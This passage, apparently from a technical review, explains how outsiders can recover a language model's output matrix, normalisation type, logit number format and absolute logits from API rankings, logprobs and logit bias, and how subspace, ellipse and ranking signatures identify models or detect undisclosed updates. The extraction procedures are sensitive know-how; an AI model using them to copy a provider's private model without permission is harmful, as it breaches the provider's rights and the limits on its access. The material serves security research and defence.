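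The restriction becomes much tighter as the vocabulary grows. For a random matrix with seven tokens and d = 3, 352 of the 5,040 conceivable orders (7 per cent) are possible. For models of realistic size, the share is so small that the set of possible rankings can identify a model. But Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a matrix that exactly fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so their attack uses statistics from many rankings to find an approximate answer.

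### Recovering the layer from rankings

The attack relies on the fact that tokens whose logits rise and fall together from prompt to prompt also tend to move up and down the ranking together. The procedure is almost the same as the one for logits:

1. Collect the full rankings for n prompts.
2. Write each ranking as a list of v numbers that give every token's position, and subtract the average position, (v + 1)/2.
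3. Stack the lists into a matrix with n rows and v columns, and compute its singular value decomposition.
4. Read d from the drop in the singular values, as with logits. The corresponding d patterns across the vocabulary approximately span the output subspace.

In the toy model, the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) have the positions 2, 3, 4 and 1, counted from the bottom. Subtracting 2.5 gives (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5), which happens to equal the centred logits. Another prompt with the logits (1, 3, 4, −1) produces the same positions. Ranking distorts the logits by discarding their spacing, so a single ranking generally doesn't lie exactly in the output subspace. The method depends on the distortion averaging out over many prompts.

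The mathematical justification starts from a classical formula. If two quantities follow a joint Gaussian distribution, their ordinary correlation ρ is related to the correlation of their ranks, ρₛ, by

ρ = 2 sin(πρₛ/6)

For example, a rank correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.518. If the model's hidden states are Gaussian, the logits are too, because they are weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, so the user can estimate the correlation between every pair of tokens' logits from their ranks. If every token's logit also has the same variance across prompts, the matrix of these correlations is proportional to W · Cov(h) · Wᵀ, where Cov(h) is the d × d covariance matrix of the hidden states. The correlation matrix then has rank d, and its columns span the same subspace as those of W.

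Computing all the correlations is slow because the correlation matrix for a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens has about 2.5 billion entries. The four-step procedure avoids this by replacing the sine with a straight line, ρ ≈ (π/3)ρₛ, so the decomposition can work directly on the rankings. Finlayson and colleagues justify this approximation for tokens with low correlations, but even at a correlation of one it is less than 5 per cent too high.

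The assumptions about the model matter more. The team compared 10,000 real hidden states with Gaussian ones and found markedly different distributions, so it regards the Gaussian assumption as a rough approximation. The assumption that all tokens' logits vary equally held much better. Across 66,000 hidden states, most tokens' logits varied by similar amounts, though a small group varied less. The proof also applies the classical formula to a different kind of rank. The formula concerns a quantity's rank among its own values in different samples, whereas an API ranks a token among the other tokens in one output. The two agree approximately if the vocabulary is large and the overall spread of logits is similar from prompt to prompt, but the proof doesn't derive this step.

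### Accuracy on an open model

Finlayson and colleagues tested the attack on a version of Pythia-70m, which has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304. They used artificial Gaussian hidden states to see how well the attack could work under ideal conditions, and then real hidden states from documents. For comparison, they used the output matrix of a sibling model trained on a version of the same data with duplicate documents left in. With full rankings, the recovered matrix was closer to the true one than the sibling's was. The attack also worked with real hidden states, though less well, and it improved as the number of rankings increased.

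The experiments used up to 65,536 rankings, over a hundred times as many outputs as an observer with exact logits would need (slightly more than 512). Building all 65,536 rankings by banning one token at a time would take about 3.3 billion calls. On an API with logit bias, the balanced search could recover all the logits for 512 prompts in about 95 million calls. The ranking attack is therefore mainly relevant to services that return long rankings directly.

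The recovered matrix was also much less accurate than one computed from logits. In tests against rankings from the true model, it could typically reproduce the order of only about the first 360 to 390 tokens, which was worse than an earlier checkpoint of the same model. From the trend with Gaussian hidden states, the team expects an almost exact copy to need an exponential number of rankings, if the error approaches zero at all. With real hidden states, departures from the assumptions leave an error that more data cannot remove.

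### How long a ranking has to be

The attack weakens quickly if the API returns only the top k tokens in order. The user can still apply the procedure by giving all other tokens the same position, but this discards most of the information about them. For Pythia-70m, the recovered matrix was more accurate than the sibling's only when k exceeded about 16,000, roughly a third of the vocabulary.

The researchers recommend k = d, the model's width, as a cautious limit. That is 512 for Pythia-70m and 4,096 for Olmo 3 8B, an open model with a vocabulary of 100,352. At k = 4,096, the matrix they recovered for Olmo was still further from the true matrix than the comparison model's was. But if a provider set k to exactly d, the limit itself would reveal the width.

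These thresholds come from one attack on two models, and a better method might succeed with shorter rankings. The experiment also judges the attack against a sibling model's similarity to the target. If the attack falls short, an attacker would have learned more from the sibling, but the rankings may still have revealed something. Even so, typical interfaces return far fewer ranks than the attack needed. An API that returns 20 tokens reveals less than a hundredth of the ranks needed on Pythia-70m. A user who could ban 300 tokens per request, as OpenAI's limit on logit bias allowed, and saw only the chosen token could rank only the top 301 tokens.

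## Identifying the normalisation layer and the number format

With a small change, the rank calculation that reveals a model's width also shows which type of normalisation comes just before the output matrix. The rounding errors that complicated the earlier measurements can reveal the number format of the logits and the constant that the softmax removes.

### LayerNorm or RMSNorm

Nearly all language models with published designs normalise the hidden state just before the output matrix, using either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Only LayerNorm centres the vector, which removes one dimension. Its bias usually restores the lost rank, however, so the raw outputs don't normally distinguish the two.

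Carlini and colleagues remove this bias by subtraction. Since it is the same for every prompt, it cancels in the difference between any two outputs. Their test has three steps:

1. Collect at least d + 1 full outputs and convert them to centred logits.
2. Compute the mean of all the outputs and subtract it from each one.
3. Compute the singular values and look at number d. If it has dropped to the level of the rounding errors, the model uses LayerNorm. If it is still large, the model uses RMSNorm.

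In the toy model with four tokens and d = 2, LayerNorm with a bias of (1, 0) allows only two hidden states, (2, −1) and (0, 1), which give the logits (2, −1, 1, 5) and (0, 1, 1, −1). These are linearly independent, so the rank is two. If each occurs equally often, their mean is (1, 0, 1, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1, 0, 3) and (−1, 1, 0, −3), which lie on one line. With RMSNorm, the hidden states could lie anywhere on a circle, and the logits would still span two dimensions after subtracting their mean.

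Raw logprobs would spoil the test, because the extra dimension from their offsets would exactly replace the one that LayerNorm removes.

The team first subtracted a single output instead of the mean. This always worked for models running at 32-bit precision, but lower precision required two adjustments. The team switched to subtracting the mean, probably because a single output carries the same rounding error into every difference, and that error can look like an extra dimension. They also calculated the mean in lower precision before converting the data to 64 bits for the singular value decomposition, which helped, though they don't explain why.

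With these adjustments, the singular value dropped for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, but not for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. It also dropped in the data from OpenAI's ada and babbage. The team expected this result because GPT-3's design came almost entirely from GPT-2. The team couldn't test the GPT-3.5 models because it had already deleted the logprobs from those models for security reasons.

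All the open models with RMSNorm also lacked bias terms, so in these results the test might have been detecting biases instead of centring. To check, the team tried Gopher-7B, a model with a published design but private weights that uses RMSNorm with biases, including one on the logits. Its d-th singular value did not drop, so the test gave no false positive.

Gopher also shows why the observer needs to know d exactly. A bias on the logits can raise the rank of the raw outputs to d + 1, and subtracting the mean lowers it back to d. Someone who only compared the two ranks could mistake this drop of one for a sign of LayerNorm.

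### Reading the number format from 20 logprobs

Computers usually store a logit as a floating-point number, which consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent selects a power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits. The numbers that a format can represent are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the spacing doubles at each power of two.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Spacing between 1 and 2 |
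|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |

Providers often compute in 16 or 8 bits to save time and memory, but their APIs usually return logprobs as 32-bit numbers. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR blog post, April 2026) shows that a customer can still infer the number format of the logits from one call that returns the logprobs of the 20 most likely tokens, without using logit bias.

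If an API returned logits, their format would be obvious, because a BF16 number written in FP32 ends in 16 zero bits. The log-softmax hides this pattern by subtracting the logarithm of the softmax denominator, an FP32 number without those zeros. But it subtracts the same number from every logit in the answer, so the customer can look for a number that, when added back, makes all 20 values exactly representable in some format.

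Zhang and colleagues start from the first logprob because trying all 2³² possible FP32 shifts would take hours. BF16 has only 65,536 values, so there are at most 65,536 candidates for the first logit, and each implies one shift. The program adds that shift to the other logprobs and rejects it if any result is not a BF16 value. The format fits if at least one shift passes. The program tests the formats from coarsest to finest and reports FP32 if no other format fits. The whole process takes milliseconds.

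The team gives an example with five tokens, for which the correct shift is about 3.1373994:

| Token | Returned logprob | Logprob plus shift | BF16 logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | −1.0123994 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| I | −2.3717744 | 0.765625 | 0.765625 |
| Space | −2.8288057 | 0.3085938 | 0.30859375 |
| You | −3.7936494 | −0.65625 | −0.65625 |
| It | −4.0592747 | −0.9218752 | −0.921875 |

The last sum is about 0.0000002 off the grid because the original subtraction rounded its result. The program therefore accepts any value within 0.00001 of the grid. This tolerance makes accidental matches only slightly more likely, because BF16 numbers near one are 0.0078 apart and only about one arbitrary number in 390 falls that close to one of them.

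If the first logit were 1.0078125, which is also a BF16 number, the shift would be about 2.0202119 and would turn the last logprob into −2.0390627. BF16 numbers with magnitudes between 2 and 4 are 0.015625 apart, and this value lies about halfway between two of them, so the program would reject the shift.

A surviving shift isn't necessarily the correct one. If the first logit were 2.140625, the next BF16 number above 2.125, all five values would move up by 0.015625 and still lie on the grid. In this example, the search identifies the format but not the absolute level of the logits.

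### When formats look alike

To measure the error rate, the team took the 32-bit logits of GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, rounded them to each format and ran the test on 100 prompts. The test misidentified FP8 E4M3 as the coarser E5M2 in 11 per cent of cases. In one such case, the true logits were 1.625, 0.625, 0.625, −0.75 and −1. E5M2 can't represent 1.625, but a shift 1.375 too large gives 3, 2, 2, 0.625 and 0.375, which E5M2 can all represent. Because the program tests E5M2 first, it stops there without testing E4M3.

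More prompts usually resolve the ambiguity, because E4M3 logits will eventually include a combination that no shift can fit to E5M2.

The team estimates the probability of BF16 logits matching FP8 by accident at about 10⁻³⁰, since each of the 20 values has about a 1 in 32 chance of lying on the coarser grid. This treats the values as independent, which they aren't. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are all multiples of 0.125, and E4M3 can represent every multiple of 0.125 between −2 and 2. If a model's top 20 logits lie between 16 and 32 and within 4 of each other, some shift will always make them look like E4M3. The team saw a few such collisions on real services and attributes them to large logits.

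### Readings of OpenAI and Google models

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to ten models that still returned logprobs, again with 100 prompts each:

| Most frequent reading | Share of prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100% | gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4, gpt-4-turbo, gemini-2.0-flash, gemini-2.0-flash-lite |
| BF16 | 100% | gpt-4o-mini, gpt-4.1, gpt-4.1-mini |
| BF16 | 98% | gpt-4.1-nano |
| BF16 | 97% | gpt-4o |

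Neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed these readings, which describe the models as they were served at the time of the test. The team suggests that OpenAI may have moved to lower-precision training and serving on newer Nvidia chips, which support BF16 directly.

The BF16 readings are stronger evidence than the FP32 ones, because a BF16 reading requires 20 values to fit a coarse grid, while FP32 is the reading that remains when no other format fits. As the team acknowledges, any 32-bit operation on the logits before the softmax, such as scaling or a penalty, can destroy the grid and produce an FP32 reading. A non-standard format would also produce an FP32 reading. GPT-4 could therefore have computed BF16 logits and rescaled them in 32 bits, in which case OpenAI changed a processing step, not the number format, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

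The three inconsistent prompts for gpt-4o gave E4M3, which fits the large-logit explanation. The two for gpt-4.1-nano gave FP16, which the team also attributes to collisions. But the program tests BF16 before FP16, so true BF16 logits should have matched BF16 first. The discrepancy could come from a rounding error larger than the tolerance or from a server that doesn't always use the same format.

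Even when the test is correct, it identifies only the format of the numbers that enter the softmax. A model can store its weights in 8 bits and still produce 16-bit logits. The test also can't distinguish FP16 from TF32, an Nvidia format with the same number of mantissa bits. It needs several logprobs from the same position, so it doesn't work on Cohere's API, which returns only the logprob of each generated token. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor and note that the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return logprobs.

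### The constant that the softmax hides

In exact arithmetic, no output can reveal the logits' absolute level. In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed that floating-point arithmetic can reveal it, even if the service returns only the chosen token. Their method requires a logit bias and uses the fact that the spacing between floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two.

Consider two tokens with the logits (30, 28), and a second model that gives them (29.875, 27.875). Both models produce the same probabilities, because all the logits differ by 0.125. The user adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4 + 3 · 2⁻²¹ to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win by 3 · 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000014, in both models. In FP32, the results differ:

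| | Logits (30, 28) | Logits (29.875, 27.875) |
|---|---|---|
| First token after bias | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, exact sum | 32 + 3 · 2⁻²¹ | 31.875 + 3 · 2⁻²¹ |
| Spacing of FP32 numbers just above the first token's result | 2⁻¹⁸ | 2⁻¹⁹ |
| Second token, rounded sum | 32 | 31.875 + 2⁻¹⁹ |
| Result | Tie | Second token wins |

Above 32, the excess of 3 · 2⁻²¹ is three eighths of a step and rounds down to zero. Below 32, it is three quarters of a step and rounds up to a full step. If the service breaks ties in favour of the first token, the two models return different tokens, so a single query distinguishes them.

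### Finding the exact logit

Chen and Gong use this effect to search for the exact value of the top logit, a. They first select two tokens. A query without any bias returns the top token, and another with a large negative bias on that token returns a second one. Up to 23 more queries find the gap between the two logits by binary search, and three more determine which token the API returns when the logits tie.

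The user then chooses a trial value p and a power of two, P, above both logits. The user adds P − p to the top token's logit, a, and P − p plus the gap between the logits to the other, so both sums equal P + a − p. The user also adds an extra step, equal to the spacing between representable numbers just below P, to the token that loses ties. If a is less than p, both sums are below P, where the spacing is fine enough for the extra step to count, and that token wins. If a is at least p, the sums are at or above P, where the spacing is twice as large and the extra step may be lost to rounding.

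For example, if P = 32 and p = 29.9375, a top logit of 30 gives sums of 32.0625, above the boundary, while a top logit of 29.875 gives sums of 31.9375, below it.

Whether the half-step disappears above P depends on where the sum falls on the coarser grid. FP32 rounds a number halfway between two neighbours to the one whose last binary digit is 0. As a − p grows one fine step at a time, the half-step is therefore lost, kept, kept and lost, and then the pattern repeats. Three queries locate a within this cycle of four. The user then tests only trial values that differ from a by a whole number of cycles, for which the half-step always disappears above P. Each answer now shows whether a is less than p, and a binary search of at most 21 queries finds a exactly.

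The total is 2 + 23 + 3 + 3 + 21 = 52 queries. A similar procedure for negative logits takes at most 49. Chen and Gong also prove that, after the tokens are selected, any method restricted to two possible answers per query needs at least 46 queries in the worst case. Their procedure uses 50 after that step, which is close to the minimum.

A user who knows that the logits are stored in BF16 has far fewer possible values to search, and 15 queries are enough once the tokens are selected. If the service also returns logprobs, the user could use the test by Zhang and colleagues to find out whether the logits are in BF16.

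The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model's logits stay exactly the same from one query to the next.
- The service adds each bias in a single FP32 operation, always picks the highest result, and resolves ties in a fixed order.
- The user knows a range that contains the top logit, and the permitted biases are large enough to move both tokens across the power of two above it.

### Tests on open models

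Chen and Gong tested the method on 11 open models with 14 million to four billion parameters, using 64 prompts for each and biases of up to 100. To choose one range for each model, they used separate prompts and read the logits directly, which an outsider couldn't do. The method recovered both logits exactly for all 504 prompts that fell within the chosen range. Of the other 200, it gave wrong answers for 103 and no answer for 97.

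A more elaborate version searches 34 ranges, checks whether each result agrees with all the answers so far, and tries other tokens if necessary. Applied to saved logits from the same prompts, it recovered 632 of 704 cases and returned no wrong answers. The remaining 72 came from two models, Pythia-160M and BLOOM-560M, and were recovered with larger biases. Without a known range, the search needs far more than 52 queries. On GPT-Neo-125M, with a real model call for every query, the full search averaged 2,428 calls per prompt.

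The pair also ran the attack through vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three widely used programs for serving language models. With two candidate ranges, the attack recovered the logits of a small Qwen3 model for all 128 prompts on each program, using about 118 calls on average. Half of these prompts were not used to design the search.

The researchers controlled all the servers and tested no commercial service, where the assumption of fixed logits is the one most likely to fail. When Chen and Gong changed the number of prompts a server processed together, the logits shifted by up to five units in the last binary place, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed. A commercial server typically combines requests from many customers, so its batches change constantly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that logprobs from such services usually vary between identical calls.

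Repeating each query can correct occasional wrong answers. In a simulation where one answer in ten was wrong, a statistical stopping rule recovered 2,502 of 2,520 cases with about 243 answers each, compared with 17 when the user asked only once. But the simulation kept the logits fixed, and if they change, there is no single exact value to recover.

### Completing the output matrix

The output matrix W recovered from probabilities is missing a vector of d numbers that is added to every row. Knowing the absolute logits for enough prompts determines this vector, up to the usual d × d ambiguity.

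Chen and Gong demonstrated this on TinyStories-260K, a 260,000-parameter model whose output matrix has 512 rows and 64 columns. They recovered the whole matrix, up to that ambiguity, from token choices alone. After alignment, its entries had an RMS error of at most about 0.000001, compared with 0.189 when they left out the shared vector. The smallest run used 96 prompts and 1.37 million token choices. Finding the absolute logits took less than 2 per cent of these choices, and the ordinary search for gaps between logits took the rest.

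Once the user has the shared vector, they can calculate the absolute level of a new prompt's logits from the gaps between them. Knowing that level has little obvious value to someone copying the model, since it doesn't affect the probabilities.

### Subtracting the maximum before adding the bias

Chen and Gong propose that the service subtract the highest logit from every logit before it adds any bias. Both (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) then become (0, −2), so no later query can distinguish them. Many softmax programs already subtract the maximum to avoid overflow, but subtracting it after adding the bias doesn't help, because the rounding has already happened.

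The researchers tested subtracting the maximum logit before and after applying the bias, using saved logits from two models with several constants added to each set. Across 38,968 comparisons between sets that differed only by a constant, the original procedure returned different tokens 2,578 times. Subtracting the maximum before the bias reduced this to zero, while subtracting it afterwards had no effect.

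The remedy also preserved ordinary uses of logit bias. It didn't change the chosen token for any of 9,216 random combinations of biases. Among 3,168 biases deliberately set extremely close to the point where two tokens tie, it changed the choice 369 times, always by separating tokens that had tied only because of rounding.

The guarantee requires the stored logits to differ by exactly the same constant, so it can fail if an earlier step has rounded them differently. Moving the subtraction can also change the effect of a repetition penalty, which discourages repeated words and can depend on the logits' absolute level. The subtraction preserves the gaps between logits, apart from rounding, so a user can still find those gaps by binary search.

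## Identifying a model and detecting its changes from its outputs

A customer who pays for a particular model usually has to trust that the provider is running it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites two cases from 2025 in which a service changed without notice. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees or a bad update.

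An auditor wants to know which model produced an output and whether the served model has changed since the last check. The geometry of the last layer can help with both. A signature here is a geometric property of a model's outputs that identifies the model. It follows from the model's architecture and parameters, so the provider doesn't have to add anything. Since 2024, Finlayson's team has described three signatures, based on the output subspace, the ellipsoid inside it and the set of possible token rankings.

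### Testing an output against a known subspace

Suppose an auditor has collected d linearly independent full outputs from a known model, centred them and made them the columns of a matrix L. To test a new centred output ℓ, the auditor uses least squares to find the weights x that bring Lx as close as possible to ℓ. The remaining distance, called the residual, is zero apart from rounding errors if the known model produced the output. The auditor doesn't need the prompt, because changing it only moves the output within the subspace spanned by the columns of L.

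In the toy model with four tokens, the first logprob is always the average of the second and fourth, as in the output (−2.44, −1.44, −0.44, −3.44). The output (−2.49, −1.49, −0.49, −2.49) must come from another model, because its second and fourth logprobs average −1.99 and its first is −2.49.

A full output must satisfy v − d − 1 independent rules of this kind. For Pythia-70m, with v = 50,304 and d = 512, that is 49,791 rules, and an unrelated model would almost never satisfy them all by chance. With logprobs for only m tokens, the auditor can check m − d − 1 rules, so the test needs at least d + 2 logprobs from the same position. APIs typically return only 20, which is far too few unless the auditor can obtain more through logit bias.

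Finlayson and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on an output from Pythia-70m at training step 120,000. They compared the output with the subspaces of earlier and later checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and of similar models. Only the checkpoint that produced the output gave a low residual. Training had tilted the subspace enough between checkpoints to tell them apart.

The team suggests using the test to catch a provider that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. Hidden instructions could make the model claim a different name, but its outputs would stay in the same subspace. However, a provider can avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly, so the lack of a match doesn't rule out that the provider is using the open model. A match also identifies only the output matrix, so the test can't distinguish between models that share this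 matrix but differ in earlier layers.

### Working out what kind of update took place

This limitation helps diagnose changes. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the subspace doesn't, the provider must have changed something before the last layer. Finlayson's team proposed four such interpretations in 2024 but didn't test them on known updates. *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) later tested some of them on Google's open model Gemma, which has a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 256,000.

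The fine-tuning of Gemma used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small correction instead of the full weights. When applied to the output matrix W, LoRA replaces it with W + AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. AB has rank at most r, so the old and new outputs together span at most d + r dimensions. Retraining the whole matrix can add up to d new dimensions.

| Model compared with Gemma | Mean distance from Gemma's subspace | Added dimensions |
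|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 0 |
| LoRA on the attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 0 |
| LoRA on the output matrix | 670,000 to 760,000 | 10 to 21 |
| Gemma-2 | 550,000 | 2,051 |

(The last column leaves out one dimension that comes from centring the logprobs.) Distance alone can't show how closely two models are related, since the lightly modified Gemma lies further from the original subspace than Gemma-2 does. Counting the added dimensions clearly separates the two cases, but it doesn't measure the rank of the update. Updates of rank 16, 32 and 64 added 10, 11 and 10 dimensions with one training set, and 15, 20 and 21 with the other. Yang and Wu attribute this to fine-tuning needing only a few directions.

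The published pseudocode would not produce these counts, because it adds one for every output outside the original subspace. For 300 outputs from a model with an altered output matrix, it would give about 300. The reported numbers make sense only if they are counts of independent new directions.

With these results, the status of the proposed readings is as follows:

| Logits | Subspace | Proposed reading | Evidence |
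|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update | None needed |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or partial fine-tuning | Yang and Wu tested fine-tuning of the attention layers; neither team tested a hidden prompt |
| Changed | A few new dimensions | LoRA update | Yang and Wu tested it on the output matrix |
| Changed | Mostly new | Full fine-tuning | Consistent with the Pythia checkpoints and Gemma-2 |

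The interpretation for hidden prompts is untested, but it follows directly from the algebra because a prompt changes the hidden state and not W. The change interpreted as full fine-tuning would also appear if the model were replaced with an unrelated one. On a real service, logprobs fluctuate between identical calls, so even establishing that the logits are the same requires a statistical test.

### The ellipse signature

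The subspace signature is easy to forge. Anyone who has recovered a model's subspace can take another model's output and move it to a nearby point in that subspace. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a stricter test based on the ellipsoid to which the final normalisation confines a model's logits. (The team calls it the model's ellipse.)

To check an output, the verifier solves for the hidden state, subtracts the bias, undoes the scaling and checks that the result has length one. In the toy model, suppose normalisation gives every hidden state a length of √5, or about 2.24. The logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 3, 3) are then genuine outputs. Their average, (1.5, 1.5, 3, 1.5), passes the subspace test but fails the stricter test, because its hidden state, (1.5, 1.5), has a length of about 2.12.

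The researchers tried this on four open models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss) and an earlier checkpoint of Olmo 2. Because the models have different vocabularies, the researchers found the tokens common to all of them, then moved each model's outputs into every other model's subspace while keeping the probabilities of the shared tokens as similar as possible. This forged the subspace signature, so only the ellipsoid could distinguish the models. The distance to the true source's ellipsoid was always the smallest, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was the other Olmo 2 checkpoint.

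The check needs only one output and the parameters of the model's final layers. A constant temperature rescales all outputs equally, so they all miss the ellipsoid by the same factor and remain recognisable. If the API returns fewer than d logprobs, the verifier sees only a projection of the ellipsoid. An output outside this projection must come from another model, but an output inside it is only weak evidence that it came from this model.

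### What it costs to forge

The obvious way to forge new outputs is to recover the ellipsoid first. The team estimates that this would take about 10.8 million full outputs for gpt-3.5-turbo, followed by the slow fitting step described earlier. A smaller sample generally wouldn't be enough, because almost any candidate output would lie on some ellipsoid that also passes through the whole sample, so the attacker couldn't tell which candidates are right. The team tried to speed up the fitting, but graphics processors ran out of memory for large models and approximations ruined the accuracy.

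This estimate assumes that the forger works only from collected outputs. Forgery would be much easier if the verifier answered unlimited requests. The midpoint between two genuine outputs lies inside the ellipsoid, and a straight line from a third genuine output through this midpoint leaves the ellipsoid at exactly one further point. The forger could submit closely spaced points along the line until the verifier accepted one. If the verifier accepts any length within 0.0001 of 1, this should take a few thousand attempts. A practical scheme would therefore have to limit how many outputs each person can submit.

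### A protocol modelled on message authentication

Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipsoid to the secret key in a message authentication code. The sender uses a key shared with the receiver to compute a short tag from the message, then sends the message and tag together. The receiver recomputes the tag, and if it matches the one received, someone with the key must have sent the message. In the proposed protocol, the ellipsoid is the key, and the logprob vector serves as both message and tag, because its position on the ellipsoid authenticates it.

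The team imagines a law that requires providers to deposit their ellipsoids with a trusted third party. If a user sues over a harmful output and the provider denies having produced it, the third party can check the logprobs against the deposited ellipsoid. The provider wouldn't have to disclose the rest of the model or its hidden prompt.

This would authenticate individual positions in a text but not their order. A dishonest user could collect genuine logprob vectors from different prompts and arrange them so that the most likely tokens spell out any sentence. The team suggests two remedies. The verifier could have access to a database of everything the model has produced, though this might be too expensive at scale. Alternatively, because a logprob vector carries information about the text before it, the verifier could use a model trained to reconstruct that text and check whether the sequence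 is consistent.

The third party must also be trustworthy, because anyone who knows the ellipsoid can forge outputs as well as check them. A digital signature avoids this problem by using two keys. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines it so that anyone can verify a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can sign one. Providers could add such signatures to their answers, and the team agrees that a proper cryptographic system would give stronger guarantees. The advantage of the ellipsoid is that it works without the provider changing its service, as long as the service returns enough logprobs, though few users would have them in practice.

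### The ranking signature

The signature that Finlayson and colleagues published in June 2026 needs only the order of the tokens. They call a ranking feasible for a model if some hidden state h makes the logits Wh fall in that order. As the vocabulary grows, feasible rankings quickly become rare. For a matrix W without special coincidences between its rows, their number Q follows the rule

Q(v, d) = Q(v − 1, d) + (v − 1) · Q(v − 1, d − 1)

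With d = 3, all 24 orders of four tokens are feasible, but only 72 of the 120 orders of five tokens are. For seven tokens, the share falls to 7 per cent (352 of 5,040). For 32,000 tokens and a width of 400, about 10²⁶⁰⁹ rankings are feasible out of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹. A ranking from one model is therefore extremely unlikely to be feasible for another by chance.

Given a candidate matrix W, a linear program can check whether a ranking is feasible. It searches for a hidden state h that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, each requiring one token's logit to exceed another's. In the toy model, the logits of tokens 1, 2 and 4 are h₁, h₂ and 2h₁ − h₂. Token 1 ranks above token 2 only if h₁ > h₂, and above token 4 only if h₂ > h₁. No hidden state satisfies both conditions, so every ranking with token 1 first is infeasible.

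For a top-k ranking, the program requires the k tokens to rank in the given order and above all other tokens. The team searched for the smallest k at which a ranking becomes infeasible, which it calls the feasibility boundary. A higher boundary means the candidate is more similar to the true model.

The main test used 100 rankings from Pythia-70m at training step 142,000:

- For the checkpoint that produced them, full rankings were feasible, apart from occasional numerical errors in the solver.
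- After one further training step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122, none of the full rankings were feasible, although the boundary stayed above the model's width of 512.
- For a sibling model whose training data still contained duplicate documents, half of the rankings were already infeasible at k = 370.
- For a random matrix, the boundary was below 100.

The team also tested one ranking from Olmo 3 8B against the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The boundary was k = 2,481, so an auditor who saw only the first 2,480 tokens of this ranking could not have ruled out the other version. Each linear program took two to three minutes, and the whole search took about half an hour. One ranking can't show how much the boundary varies, but the result suggests that distinguishing closely related models of this size can require far longer rankings than typical APIs return.

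### Why forging a set of rankings is hard

Finlayson and colleagues prove that fitting a matrix to a set of rankings is NP-hard. Their proof uses matrices with only two columns, so each token's row is a point in a plane. A direction in the plane ranks the tokens by how far their points lie along it. As the direction rotates, two tokens swap places when it passes the angle at which their points lie equally far along it. Over half a turn, every pair swaps exactly once, which reverses the original order. For example, three tokens might go through the orders 123, 132, 312 and 321.

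Sequences of orders with these properties are easy to write down, but some don't correspond to any set of points. The smallest such sequence has five tokens. Deciding whether suitable points exist is NP-hard. An efficient method for constructing a matrix from its rankings would also solve this problem, because it would produce a matrix exactly when the points exist, so such a method is unlikely to exist for all cases.

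The proof doesn't show that forging the signature of a typical language model is hard. It covers the worst case, while a forger working from a real model's rankings already knows that a suitable matrix exists. The team acknowledges that the average difficulty of such problems is unknown. Its practical evidence is limited to one small experiment with gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. The target was a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns, and gradient descent generally failed to fit more than 50 rankings. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the fitted matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the target.

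The result also applies only to attackers who see nothing but rankings. An attacker who recovers the output matrix from logits obtains WG, where G is an unknown factor, but WG allows exactly the same rankings as W. Errors in the recovered matrix would still make full rankings fail, but shorter ones might pass, as they do for the rougher matrix recovered from rankings alone.

Finally, the theorem concerns forged parameters, but a forger may need only a single convincing output. The team leaves open whether producing one is hard, for both the ellipse and the ranking signature. Slightly altered copies of a genuine ranking are easy to make. If W has no special coincidences, every feasible ranking has at least d feasible neighbours that differ from it by one swap of adjacent tokens. Swapping a random adjacent pair in a genuine Pythia-70m ranking therefore gives another feasible ranking with a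 probability of at least 512/50,303, or about 1 per cent. Such swaps don't let the forger choose what the output contains.

The team's main example is a repository that claims to contain a private model's leaked weights. If the private model's API returns long enough rankings, anyone can test whether those rankings are feasible for the leaked output matrix. Infeasible rankings would show that the leaked weights are not from the served version, though they could be from an earlier one. Feasible rankings would be strong evidence that the output matrix is real, but wouldn't authenticate the other layers.

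### Signatures and fingerprints

All three signatures are extremely sensitive to changes in the last layer. This makes them useful for detecting updates but unreliable for proving that someone has copied a model, because a thief can erase the signature with a single training step. Developers who want lasting evidence of ownership use fingerprints, which are meant to survive such changes.

Some developers implant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the owner trains the model to give a particular response to a secret prompt and later tests a suspected copy with that prompt. This can work on services that return only text, but the owner has to implant the fingerprint in advance.

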